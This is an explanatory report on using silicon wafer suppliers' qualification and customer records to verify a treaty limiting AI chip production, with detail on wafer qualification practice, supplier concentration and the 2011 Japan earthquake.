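# Wafer Supplier Qualification and Customer Records as a Way to Monitor a Chip Treaty

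## What is the proposal, and what does it rest on?

Wafer monitoring is a proposed way to check that countries are keeping to a treaty limiting the production of AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run large AI models. Under such a treaty, governments would declare their chip factories, known as fabs, to an international inspectorate and let it inspect them. It would be harder to find a fab, or a production line inside one, that a government had hidden. Fabs make chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers, which they buy from specialist companies, five of which supply most of the world. A hidden fab would have to buy wafers too, so its purchases might appear in its suppliers' records even if inspectors never found the building. No such treaty is in force, and the idea exists only in outline.

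### Wafers and fabs

Siltronic, a German wafer maker, defines a wafer as a slice of silicon about one millimetre thick with an extremely flat surface. Production starts with polysilicon, a very pure raw form of silicon. The manufacturer melts it, pulls a single cylindrical crystal out of the melt, saws the crystal into slices and polishes them. Nearly all advanced chips are made on wafers 300 millimetres across. Fabs buy these in more than one grade, including prime wafers, which are good enough to carry chips for sale, and test wafers, which fabs use to check machines and processes.

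Prime wafers also vary. According to Siltronic's *Annual Report 2025*, the company makes polished wafers for memory chips, and for complex microprocessors it makes epitaxial wafers, which have an extra layer of crystal grown on top. Each type's specification fixes many parameters, and finer circuits need wafers with more precise geometry. A fab therefore cannot simply substitute one supplier's wafers for another's.

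The fab builds circuits on the wafer in layers. For each layer, its machines lay down thin films, project a pattern onto them with light and etch away the unwanted material. A saw then cuts the finished wafer into chips, and the silicon leaves the factory inside the product. Treaty drafts usually single out lithography machines, the tools that project the pattern. A fab buys such a machine once and runs it for years, but it has to replace every wafer it uses. A line that starts 10,000 wafers a month needs 120,000 a year, and if deliveries stop, it can run only until its stock runs out.

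Some arithmetic shows what kind of purchase an inspectorate would be looking for. A 300 mm disc has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. Take a processor of 800 square millimetres, roughly the size of the largest AI chips. Dividing one area by the other gives 88, but rectangular chips fit badly along a round edge. A standard approximation allows for this:

chips per wafer ≈ πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

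Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one chip, and the result is about 65 chips per wafer. Ten thousand processors would take about 154 wafers, plus extra wafers to make up for defective chips and to make the memory chips that sit beside each processor. A working line uses far more wafers than this in a month. The silicon in any one batch of chips is therefore too little to stand out, but the regular purchases that keep a hidden fab running could reveal it.

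### The five suppliers

Siltronic's main competitors are Shin-Etsu and SUMCO of Japan, GlobalWafers of Taiwan, and SK Siltron of South Korea. Siltronic, a German company, estimates that it and these four competitors together met roughly 75 percent of global demand in 2025. Smaller makers, including Chinese companies such as National Silicon Industry Group and Xi'an Eswin, supply the rest.

That share has been falling. Siltronic's *Annual Report 2020* put it at roughly 90 percent, and its *Annual Report 2023* put it at roughly 85. In five years, other suppliers' share has grown from about a tenth to about a quarter, which is a problem for any scheme that relies on five companies' records. However, these estimates are one competitor's round numbers, and they cover semiconductor wafers in general. The five may well hold more than three quarters of the market for the 300 mm prime wafers used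 in the most advanced chips, but Siltronic's overall figure is not enough to establish that.

Newcomers face high barriers. Siltronic decided in July 2021 to build a second 300 mm plant in Singapore, produced the first test wafers there in November 2023, and began operations at the start of 2024, even with decades of experience copying processes it already ran in Germany. In 2023, when its spending peaked, the group invested about €1.3 billion across all its sites. A state that wanted its own wafer supply only for a hidden fab would need years and a great deal of money. But if a state already has domestic wafer makers, its fabs could buy from them without any of the five knowing.

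Wafers are also not always made in the supplier's home country. Siltronic produces in Germany, Singapore and the United States, so a reporting duty under German law would have to apply to plants abroad to cover its whole output. The company sells mainly to the firms that make the chips, without a trader in between, which would help an inspectorate. Its three largest customers in 2025 were Intel, Samsung and TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer.

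### What treaty proposals cover

Proposals for AI treaties cover chip production because monitoring it is easier than searching for hidden data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, preferred tracking chips from the factory onward, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow and partly because many small data centres can increasingly work together on one training run. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. An H100's area is close to the 800 square millimetres assumed above, so the processors for a 10-megawatt data centre could come from fewer than two hundred wafers if few chips failed.

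The fullest draft treaty is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. The treaty, led by the United States and China, would cap the computation used to train a model and move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into declared and monitored facilities. Under Article VI, a technical body would coordinate monitoring of chip factories and "key inputs to chip production", to track every new chip and prevent an unmonitored supply chain from forming. Monitoring would begin with the fabrication of processors and memory and continue through testing, packaging and assembly. Any factory that could not be monitored would have to stop making AI chips.

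The phrase "key inputs" is broad enough to include wafers, but the authors' example is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Article VI's rules on sales also cover chips and chip-making equipment but do not mention materials. The draft leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that has not yet been written. Scher and colleagues also acknowledged that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist.

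Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) do mention silicon wafers by name in a shorter paper from the same institute, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They list the measures a government would need to stop dangerous AI development, one of which is to restrict access to critical equipment, such as EUV machines, and to material inputs, such as silicon wafers. They grade this measure "medium" for technological readiness, meaning it would take significant effort to put into practice. They grade watching for the construction of new fabs "high", meaning no technological hurdle stands in the way.

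A restriction on wafer sales is meant to prevent a delivery, while sales records help an inspectorate find one that has already happened or is under way. Both require the seller to establish who is buying and tell someone, because no government can enforce a limit on sales without that information. Barnett and colleagues also sketched a complete moratorium on new AI chips, under which wafer orders would be easier to interpret. The most advanced fabs would have little reason to buy wafers at all, so an inspectorate would not have to separate permitted purchases from forbidden ones.

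*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to proposing the use of customer records. It proposes an international register of components critical to making advanced chips, such as process gases, photoresists (the light-sensitive coatings that take the circuit pattern) and quartz parts for process chambers. The list omits silicon wafers, but it is meant as a starting point for regulators to update. The paper also proposes a separate registry to which chip manufacturers, fabs and "semiconductor suppliers" would report production volumes, technical specifications and sales records. Inspectors would compare the entries with factory logs and with customs and shipping documents. If "semiconductor suppliers" includes the companies that sell wafers to fabs, this registry would contain much of what wafer monitoring needs. That reading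 is doubtful, because the paper mentions only manufacturers of high-performance chips when it specifies who must register.

The closest published precursor to the idea is *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which distinguishes three ways a state could make AI chips in secret. It could under-report the output of declared machines, hide extra machines inside a declared fab, or build an undeclared fab. To detect the first two, inspectors would monitor the declared fab's purchases for materials missing from its declarations. They cannot do this for a fab they do not know exists, so they would instead "monitor the sales of fab suppliers" for undeclared purchases of materials or machines.

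Wafer monitoring applies that remedy to one material. No published proposal appears to go further and describe monitoring through wafer makers' customer records, specifying which companies would report, what they would hand over and to whom, and how an inspectorate would recognise a suspicious order.

One objection to monitoring wafer records is that covert fabs cannot produce frontier AI chips today. Koopmanschap and Barten judged this to be so because such a fab is too large and complex to build in secret, and they expected it to hold for the coming years. Their comparison of eight sets of proposals has an entry for export controls on fab equipment but none for materials. The objection is strong for a secret factory built from nothing to make the best chips, but weaker for hidden capacity in a country that already runs large fabs, where the building is known and only the production is secret.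 Koopmanschap and Barten also expected the protection to fade as the computation needed for a dangerous system falls, because simpler chips from smaller fabs would become good enough. Even so, they thought such fabs would remain easier to find than the data centres using the chips, and they suggested tracking chip-making equipment as an extra safeguard. To add to these methods, wafer records would have to show something that equipment records and satellite images miss.

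### Two separate claims

The case for wafer monitoring depends on two claims, and evidence for one is no evidence for the other.

The first is that fabs change wafer suppliers slowly enough for an outsider to notice. Before a fab uses a supplier's wafers in chips for sale, it tests them and audits the plant that made them, a process called qualification. Approval usually covers one supplier's wafer, from one plant, for one product or process. Repeating the work is expensive, so fabs tend to keep the suppliers they have. Siltronic opened a new plant in Singapore at the start of 2024 and was still completing key customer qualifications there during 2025. This is consistent with the claim but weak evidence for it, because demand was below the company's original expectations and customers had little reason to rush. A government in a hurry might also accept wafers that a commercial fab would reject.

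The claim also needs adjusting for a fab that is both new and undeclared. It has no previous supplier to leave, so there is no switch to detect. Its first qualification might still be visible as a request for samples from an unfamiliar customer, or for delivery to an unfamiliar address, followed by growing orders. A declared fab with a hidden line can avoid a new qualification by ordering more of a wafer it has already approved.

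The second claim is that the wafer makers would share the records that show these events. This depends more on companies and governments than on technology, since chipmakers generally treat their purchase volumes as trade secrets. The treaty literature offers little help here because proposals tend to assume that suppliers will cooperate. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), for instance, would enlist Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, which make chip-design software, to check that nobody uses their tools to break an agreement. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) is more cautious about financial records, a comparable source of business data, because bank secrecy laws and a lack of international cooperation could limit what investigators learn. Wafer makers' records raise the same problems of secrecy and cooperation, in at least four jurisdictions.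 Koopmanschap and Barten assessed only technical feasibility and left out the legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions on which the second claim depends.

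## How does a fab qualify a wafer supplier, and how long does it take?

A fab approves a new wafer in stages. It starts with a written specification, then tests samples, and orders regular deliveries only after it has made working chips on the new wafers. This typically takes three to six months for an established supplier's plant. The fab tests wafers to protect its yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work, and it decides how much testing is enough.

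Qualification practice varies between companies, and little of it is public. Nair and Chin (2019) remarked in *General Process Change Qualification framework for Wafer Fabrication* that outsiders often know little about how chipmakers qualify changes. But most fabs follow the same broad sequence.

### From specification to full supply

The fab and the wafer maker first agree on a specification. It fixes the wafer's diameter, thickness and resistivity (how strongly the silicon resists an electric current) and sets limits on flatness, warping, surface particles, crystal defects and metal contamination. Customers' requirements differ so much that wafer makers offer many products. SunEdison Semiconductor, which GlobalWafers bought in 2016, had about 1,965 products, according to its *Form 10-K* for 2015. It also employed more than 30 field application engineers, who led the qualification of new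 products with its main customers.

Next, the wafer maker sends samples with its own measurements, and the fab repeats the measurements. Flatness matters because a lithography machine can keep only a very thin layer in focus, so a bump of tens of nanometres can blur the pattern. An instrument finds particles by scanning the surface with a laser and counting the flashes of scattered light. To detect metals such as iron and copper, a laboratory dissolves the wafer's outermost layer in acid and runs the liquid through a mass spectrometer.

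Crystal defects are harder to judge because some are useful. Small clusters of oxygen deep in the wafer trap stray metals, but clusters near the surface can ruin transistors. SEMI is the industry association that publishes many of the standard test methods. Its *Silicon Wafer NA TC Chapter Meeting Minutes* (2025) list a new guide to measuring the density of these defects and the depth of the clean layer above them.

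Other faults appear only when a laboratory builds something on the wafer. In SEMI's M51 method, the laboratory grows a gate oxide, the thin insulating film beneath a transistor's control electrode, on the sample and raises the voltage across it until the insulation fails. Failure at a low voltage points to defects in the silicon underneath. A related method, M60, measures how long the film survives under electrical stress. SEMI's *Silicon Wafer Japan TC Chapter Meeting Minutes* (2025) list M51 for revision, and the 2026 minutes list M60.

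The fab's quality staff also visit the plant to audit it. Good samples prove only that the plant can make a few good wafers, so the auditors check how steadily the crystal pullers and polishing lines run, whether the plant can trace each wafer back to its crystal, and how it responds to complaints. Outside certificates can cover some of these checks. *Substrate Vendor Alternate* (2025), a notice from the American transistor maker EPC about a second wafer source, mentions that the new supplier, Wafer Works, holds IATF 16949, the car industry's quality-management certificate.

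The most informative test is the split lot. Fabs usually move wafers in lots of up to 25. Engineers fill a lot partly with the wafers they already use and partly with the candidate's, send it through the same machines, and compare the finished chips. Fabs can also compare whole lots. *Qualification Report* (Qiao, 2021) does this for a new source of the crystal layer on silicon carbide wafers. In the first test, 95.15 percent of the chips from the evaluation lot worked, against 94.99 percent from the control lot. AI chips use silicon instead, but the comparison works the same way.

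A gap that small could easily be chance. To tell two yields, p₁ and p₂, apart reliably, a fab needs roughly this many chips on each side:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.84 allows a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 20 percent chance of missing a real difference. Suppose a fab gets 65 large AI processors from each wafer, and 60 percent of them work. Twelve wafers on each side of the comparison give 780 chips, enough to detect a drop of about seven percentage points. To detect a drop of two points, the fab needs about 9,500 chips, or 146 wafers, on each side. In practice it needs more, because chips on the same wafer tend to fail together. The fab will therefore detect bad wafers with one split lot, but it may use slightly inferior wafers for weeks before noticing.

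Counting failures is a crude measure, so engineers also record electrical values such as leakage current, both on finished chips and on small test structures beside them. For products sold to carmakers, a checklist at the American chipmaker onsemi includes data from three qualification lots and one control lot, at three temperatures. Staff report the results as an index called Cpk, the distance from the average measurement to the nearest permitted limit, divided by three standard deviations. A higher Cpk means fewer chips come close to the limit.

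Reliability tests then age the chips artificially. Typical tests listed by ASM International, a society for materials engineers, include 1,000 hours (about six weeks) at 85 °C and 85 percent humidity, and up to 2,000 hours (about twelve weeks) of storage at 150 °C. Several stress tests in AEC-Q100, the car industry's standard for integrated circuits, use samples from three lots, according to Lilani, Yarbrough and colleagues. The chipmaker then supplies the stress data with a certificate of design and construction.

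If the results are good, the fab approves the wafer for limited production. It makes a small share of its saleable chips on the new wafers, monitors the yield and gradually raises its orders. If a problem appears later, the fab can trace a wafer to its maker, because the industry's marking standards include a code for each supplier. The current register of these codes is SEMI's *List of Wafer Supplier Identification Codes* (2026).

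Each step leaves documents with both companies. The usual division is roughly this:

| Step | What the wafer maker keeps | What the fab keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Agreed limits, customer's name, product code | Agreed limits, and the process they serve |
| Samples | Sample order, delivery address, measurements | Its own inspection results |
| Plant audit | Auditors' findings, list of corrections | Full audit report |
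| Split lots | At most a summary of the result | Yields and electrical data for both groups |
| Reliability tests | Usually only pass or fail | Full test data |
| Small-volume supply | Approval notice, first orders, shipping papers | Approval file, yield by supplier |
| Full supply | Forecasts, orders, shipments, complaints | Stock, wafer use, list of all approved suppliers |

The best evidence of a qualification is the chip data, which stay with the buyer. An inspectorate looking for a hidden fab could not get them, so it would have to work from the wafer maker's specifications, sample orders, audit files and shipping papers.

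### How long the process takes

SunEdison Semiconductor said publicly that its customers typically took three to six months to qualify one of its plants for one product, and could take up to a year. One round of qualification takes about five months: a few weeks for samples, often about three months for a batch of advanced chips to go through the fab, and six weeks for a 1,000-hour stress test. A fab that waits for the results of one batch before it starts the next could easily need a year.

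However, the figure comes from an established supplier whose ten largest customers had all bought from it for more than a decade. The figure is also about ten years old, and processes have become more demanding since, so approvals for the most advanced chips may now take longer.

At Siltronic's new Singapore plant, a more recent case, roughly a year and a half to two years passed between the first test wafers and broad customer approval in 2025. Much of that time went into starting up the plant, and demand was weak, so a single customer in a hurry would probably have needed less. The approvals also affected the company's public accounts, though these don't name the customers. Once the approvals were in place, Siltronic began to depreciate the plant, or charge its cost against profits, which lowered results from the second half of 2025.

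Few public figures show how long it takes to qualify a wholly new supplier. It should take longer than qualifying another plant from an existing supplier, because the fab has no delivery history to rely on and must examine the entire company. A year or more seems plausible for a careful commercial buyer, but this is a guess based on the cases above.

### What an approval covers

Because approval is tied to a plant, even a trusted supplier has to qualify again when it moves production. SunEdison Semiconductor warned investors that it might not be able to move a product to another plant quickly if customers had approved only one plant to make it. In July 2015 it decided to close its plant in Ipoh, Malaysia, and move the work to Novara in Italy and other sites. It expected this to take until the end of 2016, but that time also covered winding down a site with about 650 employees.

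Customers may even want to approve the raw material. SunEdison Semiconductor had bought most of its polysilicon from a Texas plant that stopped production. The company began qualifying polysilicon from a new plant it partly owned in South Korea with its customers, and warned that the new source might fail to qualify.

Buyers also control changes inside a plant they have already approved. Qorvo, an American maker of radio chips, generally requires suppliers to get its approval for a major change, according to its *Supplier Process Change Request Work Instructions*. Suppliers collect data under an agreed plan and may apply the change to high-volume products only after Qorvo's evaluation succeeds. For lesser changes, they may only have to notify Qorvo. Where wafer makers face similar rules, they keep adding to their records on a regular customer for as long as they supply it.

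Fabs avoid depending on one source by approving several suppliers, or several plants of the same supplier, in advance. Customers had approved many of SunEdison Semiconductor's products at more than one plant. When the March 2011 earthquake disrupted its Japanese plant, the company moved 200 mm production to plants that customers had approved or were qualifying. The Dutch chipmaker NXP added a second source of epitaxial wafers to secure its supply in case demand rose or the market changed, according to its *IQE EPI Supplier Release as 2nd Source for PIN Diode Products* (2018).

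The habit of approving several suppliers weakens the case for wafer monitoring. A fab with three approved suppliers can move orders from one to another without any new qualification. The two wafer makers involved would each see only a known customer buying more or less than before, which is normal in an industry with large swings in demand. An inspectorate would need both companies' records to recognise the shift, and would then learn only that the fab had changed its purchasing.

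### Do chipmakers have to tell their own customers?

Chipmakers' customers often want to know when the material in a product changes, and some chipmakers post notices of these changes online. A change of wafer supplier might therefore be visible without access to the wafer maker's records.

The general standard for notifying customers of product and process changes is J-STD-046A, from JEDEC, an American standards body for the semiconductor industry. The current edition, *Customer Notification Standard for Product/Process Changes by Electronic Product Suppliers* (2025), applies to suppliers of electronic products and the customers affected by a change. NXP's *Change Management and Customer Communication* describes how one company follows the standard. An internal board approves the change, NXP gives customers 90 days' notice, and it treats a customer's silence for 30 days as acceptance.

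It is less clear whether a new wafer supplier counts as a change that needs a notice. ECIA (2015), a trade body for component makers and distributors, proposed listing "Material and material source" among the changes that may need a notice. This suggests that the rules at the time did not plainly cover a new source of the same material.

AEC-Q100 is mainly about testing. Renesas' *AEC-Q100 Qualification* explains that the standard sets out how to qualify new chips and major changes to existing ones. A chipmaker still has to decide whether a different wafer supplier is a major change.

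*Customer Notifications of Product and/or Process Changes (PCN) of Electronic Components* (2024), a guideline from the German electrical industry association ZVEI, covers parts for cars. It always requires chipmakers to notify customers of a new wafer diameter, a new substrate material or a move to another chip factory. They must report a change of wafer supplier only if they see a potential effect on their contract, on the customer's manufacturing, or on the part's function, quality or reliability.

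An older version of ZVEI's form, which Analog Devices' *Delta Qualification Matrix* (2019) reproduces, gives examples of when a chipmaker has to notify its customers about a new wafer supplier. It doesn't have to if the wafers have the same composition and leave the chip's electrical behaviour unchanged, but it does if they could alter the substrate material or the electrical behaviour. The form's remarks note that a new wafer is difficult to qualify on a finished integrated circuit, and recommend measuring test structures instead. Out of more than thirty possible tests and checks, the form marks three for a change of wafer supplier and about twenty for moving chip production to another site.

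Some companies notify customers of a change even when they expect it to have no effect. EPC announced in September 2025 that it had qualified Wafer Works for five products, as Siltronic was ending production of six-inch wafers. EPC saw no change in the products' form, fit or function, but gave customers 30 days to object. NXP issued an advance notice about its second source in July 2018 and planned to issue the final notice twelve weeks later.

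Such notices would do little to reveal a hidden fab, because chipmakers send them to customers and a fab that secretly supplies its own government has no outside customers to inform. The car industry's rules also do not cover data-centre processors. An inspectorate could still use the notices to check a declared fab's explanation for a change of supplier.

### Could a fab skip qualification?

A fab can physically run wafers that it has not qualified. 300 mm wafers have standard dimensions, so the machines can handle those from any maker. Qualification itself depends on this, since every split lot sends unapproved wafers through production machines. Fabs also routinely run test wafers. SunEdison Semiconductor described its test wafers as substantially the same as its polished wafers in cleanliness, and sometimes in flatness, but with generally less strict specifications in other respects.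 Factory software may block a lot that lacks approval, but the fab's managers can override it.

A fab can print circuits on unqualified wafers, but it risks a lower yield. Some wafers have physical faults that cause problems. A badly warped wafer may not lie flat in the lithography machine, and one carrying traces of copper can contaminate the equipment it passes through. An unapproved wafer may have neither fault. The lack of a lithography machine is a stronger physical barrier, because a fab cannot print circuits without one.

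Commercial fabs wait for qualification because mistakes are expensive. An advanced fab has months of production in progress, and a fault in the wafers may appear only after hundreds of processing steps. Its customers may then demand compensation or go elsewhere. Even so, ordinary commercial rules allow fabs to move faster in some cases. ZVEI's guideline entitles chipmakers to change their processes and allows them to agree with customers on a different procedure after a disaster. A government that urgently wanted AI chips and could tolerate more failures would have much less reason to wait.

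A careful buyer therefore chooses to spend three to six months on qualification, but a reckless one could skip it. It could put the first delivery straight into production and learn how good the wafers were from the finished chips about three months later. The wafer maker might notice a large first order from a customer that had asked for no samples and sent no auditors.

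## How fast have fabs changed suppliers when they had to?

In past emergencies, fabs have moved orders between suppliers they had already approved within a few days to a few weeks. Starting with an unapproved supplier took longer, probably one to three months, but no public record of a wafer case is precise enough to confirm that range. The main evidence comes from the 2011 earthquake in Japan, which immediately stopped a large share of the world's 300 mm wafer production.

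### What else ties a fab to its suppliers

Long-term contracts and prepayments also tie a fab to the suppliers it has qualified. Under a long-term agreement, a chipmaker commits to buying a set volume of wafers over several years, often at fixed prices, and the wafer maker reserves capacity for it. Some chipmakers pay part of the price in advance. The wafer maker spends this money on new plant and deducts it from later bills, so a chipmaker that leaves early may struggle to get the rest back. Siltronic took such prepayments while building its second 300 mm plant in Singapore.

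These agreements seem to fix prices more firmly than delivery dates. Siltronic blamed its weaker 2025 results partly on price pressure outside its long-term agreements, which suggests that contracted prices fell less. It expected that pressure to continue in 2026. But in the downturn of 2023 and 2024, chipmakers with full warehouses asked wafer makers, including Siltronic and GlobalWafers, to deliver contracted wafers later than planned. The wafer makers often agreed, since suing a longtime customer would risk losing it.

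In July 2026, the American memory maker Micron reached what GlobalWafers (2026) called a "mutual intent" to set up a ten-year supply agreement between the two companies. Micron is expected to provide 500 million dollars in financing for GlobalWafers' operations in the United States, which include a 300 mm plant in Sherman, Texas. *Micron's 10-year deal with GlobalWafers signals tighter 12-inch supply* (Chen, 2026) described the agreement as the longest in GlobalWafers' history and potentially the largest. The companies left the details to later contracts. If they sign on those terms, the financing will give Micron a strong reason to keep buying from GlobalWafers into the mid-2030s.

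Ten years earlier, wafer buyers made far weaker commitments. In 2015, SunEdison Semiconductor sold its wafers through purchase orders or through agreements of a year or less that gave only estimated quantities. Its customers generally did not have to buy a minimum amount. Samsung had sold all its shares in the company by July 2015 but was still its largest customer that year, with about 21 percent of sales. The company's main customers stayed for years, so something other than contracts must have kept them. The cost of qualifying a replacement was probably part of the reason. National loyalty may also have contributed, since SunEdison Semiconductor believed that some buyers paid extra for wafers from a domestic maker.

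Contracts are a weaker obstacle for a government than for a company. A long-term agreement usually sets a minimum purchase but lets the buyer order more elsewhere, so a fab can add a supplier without dropping one. Breaking a contract is also cheap compared with the value of the chips. If a blank 300 mm wafer costs 120 dollars, a fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month would owe about 14 million dollars for a year of wafers it never collected. A finished wafer of the most advanced chips sells for well over 10,000 dollars, so less than a week's output would cover that.

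### The earthquake of March 2011

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake off north-eastern Japan stopped three important wafer plants. The largest, Shin-Etsu's plant at Shirakawa in Fukushima prefecture, made a fifth of the world's 300 mm wafers, or 600,000 to 700,000 a month, according to *A Quake Breaks a Supply Chain* (2020). A silicon crystal takes more than a day to pull from the melt, and the shaking and power failure ruined those that were growing at the time. The other two plants were SUMCO's at Yonezawa and one at Utsunomiya belonging to MEMC, whose semiconductor wafer business later became SunEdison Semiconductor.

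*Japan earthquake suspends supply of raw material* (Cuya, 2011) cited an estimate by the research firm IHS iSuppli that Shirakawa made 20 percent of the world's semiconductor wafers and Utsunomiya another 5 percent. Newspapers repeated the 25 percent total, but it is probably too high, because it seems to treat Shirakawa's share of 300 mm wafers as a share of all wafers. At 650,000 wafers a month and about 110 square inches per wafer, Shirakawa's 300 mm output was roughly 214 million square inches a quarter. That was about 9 percent of the 2,287 million square inches shipped worldwide in the first quarter of 2011, as reported in Solid State Technology's *Silicon wafer shipments ride out Japan disaster* (2011). DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, put the plant's capacity at up to 800,000 of these wafers a month, which would still be less than 12 percent. But Shirakawa's share of 300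 mm production, about a fifth, was what mattered to makers of advanced chips, because they could not use smaller wafers instead.

The plants recovered at different speeds. The dates below come from Semiconportal's *Quake damage recovery list*, CHEManager's *Shin-Etsu Aims To Lift Output At Quake-Hit Plant By Late June* (2011) and MEMC's first-quarter results.

| Plant | Restart | Full output | Main substitutes |
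|---|---|---|---|
| Shirakawa (Shin-Etsu) | Partial, 20 April | Target of late June or July | Stock, Shin-Etsu's other plants, rival makers |
| Yonezawa (SUMCO) | Partial, by 12 April | Expected in May | SUMCO plants in western Japan |
| Utsunomiya (MEMC) | By 12 April | Early May | Stock; other MEMC plants for 200 mm wafers |

Outside forecasters gave very different dates for Shirakawa's recovery. The Columbian's *Japan disaster exposes supply crisis* (2011) reported that an iSuppli analyst in Japan did not expect the plant to return to full strength until October. If it instead met its own target and raised output steadily from 20 April to the start of July, it lost about 1.6 million wafers. Chipmakers had to replace those wafers or make fewer chips.

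### How buyers filled the gap

Fabs used up stock first. In April Shin-Etsu was shipping wafers it had made before the earthquake, according to Evertiq's *Shin-Etsu stops production at optical fiber preform plant* (2011). Analysts quoted in The Columbian thought there were enough 300 mm wafers to last through May. TrendForce's *2H'Apr. concerned DRAM Vendors and aggressive procurement increased DDR3 average price* (2011) estimated that makers of DRAM, the main working memory in computers, could carry on until the end of June. Buyers therefore had two and a half to three and a half months to find replacements, about as long as a quick qualification takes.

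The next source of wafers was the damaged companies' own plants elsewhere. Shin-Etsu turned to its other sites around the world, and its American subsidiary in Vancouver, Washington, ran at maximum capacity. SUMCO had six other facilities working normally in Japan and began backup production in the west of the country. Because fabs approve wafers plant by plant, these moves were fast only where customers had already approved the second plant. Shin-Etsu and SUMCO did not publish how often customers had done so.

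After the 2011 earthquake, MEMC quickly moved its 200 mm wafer production from Utsunomiya, Japan, to Ipoh, Malaysia. Evertiq reported at the time that Utsunomiya's 200 mm capacity was small and that MEMC had already planned to move it in the third quarter of 2011. The transfer therefore shows how fast a company can finish a move that its customers have been preparing for, but not how fast it could make one from scratch. For its 300 mm wafers, which are more relevant here, MEMC repaired the Japanese plant, which returned to its earlier output within about eight weeks. The earthquake cost the company $9.3 million in the first quarter.

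Chipmakers that had several suppliers barely needed to switch, because they could change the size of their orders instead. According to Evertiq's *Effects on global DRAM capacity* (2011), Samsung got most of its wafers from SUMCO's plant in Kyushu, far from the damage, and from its own group. The Taiwanese memory makers Nanya and Inotera bought mainly from Formosa Sumco, a local producer, and Winbond had many suppliers. Toshiba also had sources besides Shin-Etsu and decided to give its flash memory plants priority for the wafers it had.

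Others depended heavily on Shirakawa. TrendForce found that Elpida of Japan and its Taiwanese partner Rexchip got most of their wafers there. Powerchip, also in Taiwan, got a quarter of its wafers there, mainly for its 45-nanometre products. DIGITIMES reported within a week of the earthquake that Powerchip was considering switching to epitaxial wafers if the shortage continued. Changing the type of wafer is a bigger step than changing the supplier, because the silicon under every transistor is different. Powerchip was apparently already considering it, which suggests that a chipmaker short of wafers will accept technical risks it would normally refuse.

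Hynix, the South Korean memory maker now called SK hynix, came closest to a documented emergency switch of suppliers. Evertiq's article on DRAM capacity is unclear, describing Hynix as searching for new suppliers in one passage and its production as unaffected in another. By 26 April, TrendForce estimated that Hynix had been getting 20 percent of its wafers from Shirakawa and would buy the extra volume it needed from LG's wafer business, now SK Siltron, and others. Hynix had therefore chosen its replacement suppliers within about six and a half weeks. TrendForce did not mention whether Hynix had already approved LG's wafers for the products in question. It may well have, since both companies were South Korean and LG was one of the world's five big wafer makers.

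There is less evidence on suppliers that were definitely new. Four weeks after the earthquake, *Quake-induced Orders Inundate Top Two Foundries' Capacities* (Liu, 2011) reported that many chipmakers had found alternative sources in Taiwan, the United States and South Korea. Many of these sources' products still had to pass chipmakers' tests, and together the sources were likely to supply only 30 to 50 percent of what Japan had delivered before. A week later, DIGITIMES reported that chipmakers in South Korea and Taiwan had obtained support from local wafer producers. Finding a willing supplier therefore took weeks, and testing was still unfinished about a month after the earthquake.

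Global supply did not collapse. Worldwide wafer shipments rose 5 percent in the second quarter of 2011, to 2,392 million square inches, according to industry figures reported by Solid State Technology. Wafer makers outside the damaged area had room to produce more. WACKER, the German chemical group that then owned Siltronic, confirmed that its semiconductor orders increased after the Japanese stoppages. Siltronic used only 74 percent of its capacity that year, according to WACKER's *Production Output Up 24 Percent*, although a weak fourth quarter lowered that average.

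The shipment figures are reassuring about the total quantity of wafers but show little about individual fabs. They cover wafers of every size, including test wafers, and some of the increase may have come from stock. Liu reported that Broadcom, Qualcomm and other chip companies had increased their orders at TSMC and UMC, Taiwan's two largest contract chipmakers, in case wafers ran out later.

The timing of the repairs also limits what we can conclude from 2011. Yonezawa and Utsunomiya were due back at full output in May, and Shirakawa was already making some wafers by late April. A new supplier that started tests in late March would have needed until late June at the earliest to complete a normal three-month qualification. By then the original suppliers were nearly back. Some fabs probably abandoned qualifications they had begun, or finished them without urgency to have a backup for future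 disruptions. The earthquake is good evidence that fabs can move quickly among approved suppliers, but no large fab had to switch entirely to a new supplier, so we don't know how quickly one could.

### Later shocks

No wafer disruption since 2011 has tested buyers as hard as that year's did. On 1 January 2024 an earthquake struck Japan's west coast, and Shin-Etsu and GlobalWafers shut plants in Niigata for inspection. EP&T's *Earthquake halts silicon wafer facility in Japan* (2024) expected little effect, because the chip industry was in a downturn and had parts in stock. SUMCO reported no effects. EP&T also noted that most of Shin-Etsu's crystal growing was still in the Fukushima area, so its customers had evidently not made it move its most delicate work somewhere safer in the thirteen years since Shirakawa stopped.

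Buyers do not always have spare wafers to draw on. SEMI described a shortage of 300 mm wafers that began in 2017 and pushed chipmakers' wafer stocks to record lows. If an earthquake had hit Shirakawa that year, fabs would have had less time to test replacements and would have found fewer wafers for sale. Whether a chipmaker can wait for a proper qualification therefore depends partly on when the disruption happens.

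Governments can also cause supply shocks, and the clearest example involves materials other than wafers. On 1 July 2019 Japan announced tighter controls, effective three days later, on exports to South Korea of photoresist, hydrogen fluoride (which etches and cleans wafers) and fluorinated polyimide (a film used in flexible screens). Exporters had been able to ship under general licences lasting up to three years, but now they needed a separate licence for each contract, and a decision could take about 90 days. South Korea bought more than 90 percent of its imported photoresist and fluorinated polyimide from Japan, and a little under half of its hydrogen fluoride.

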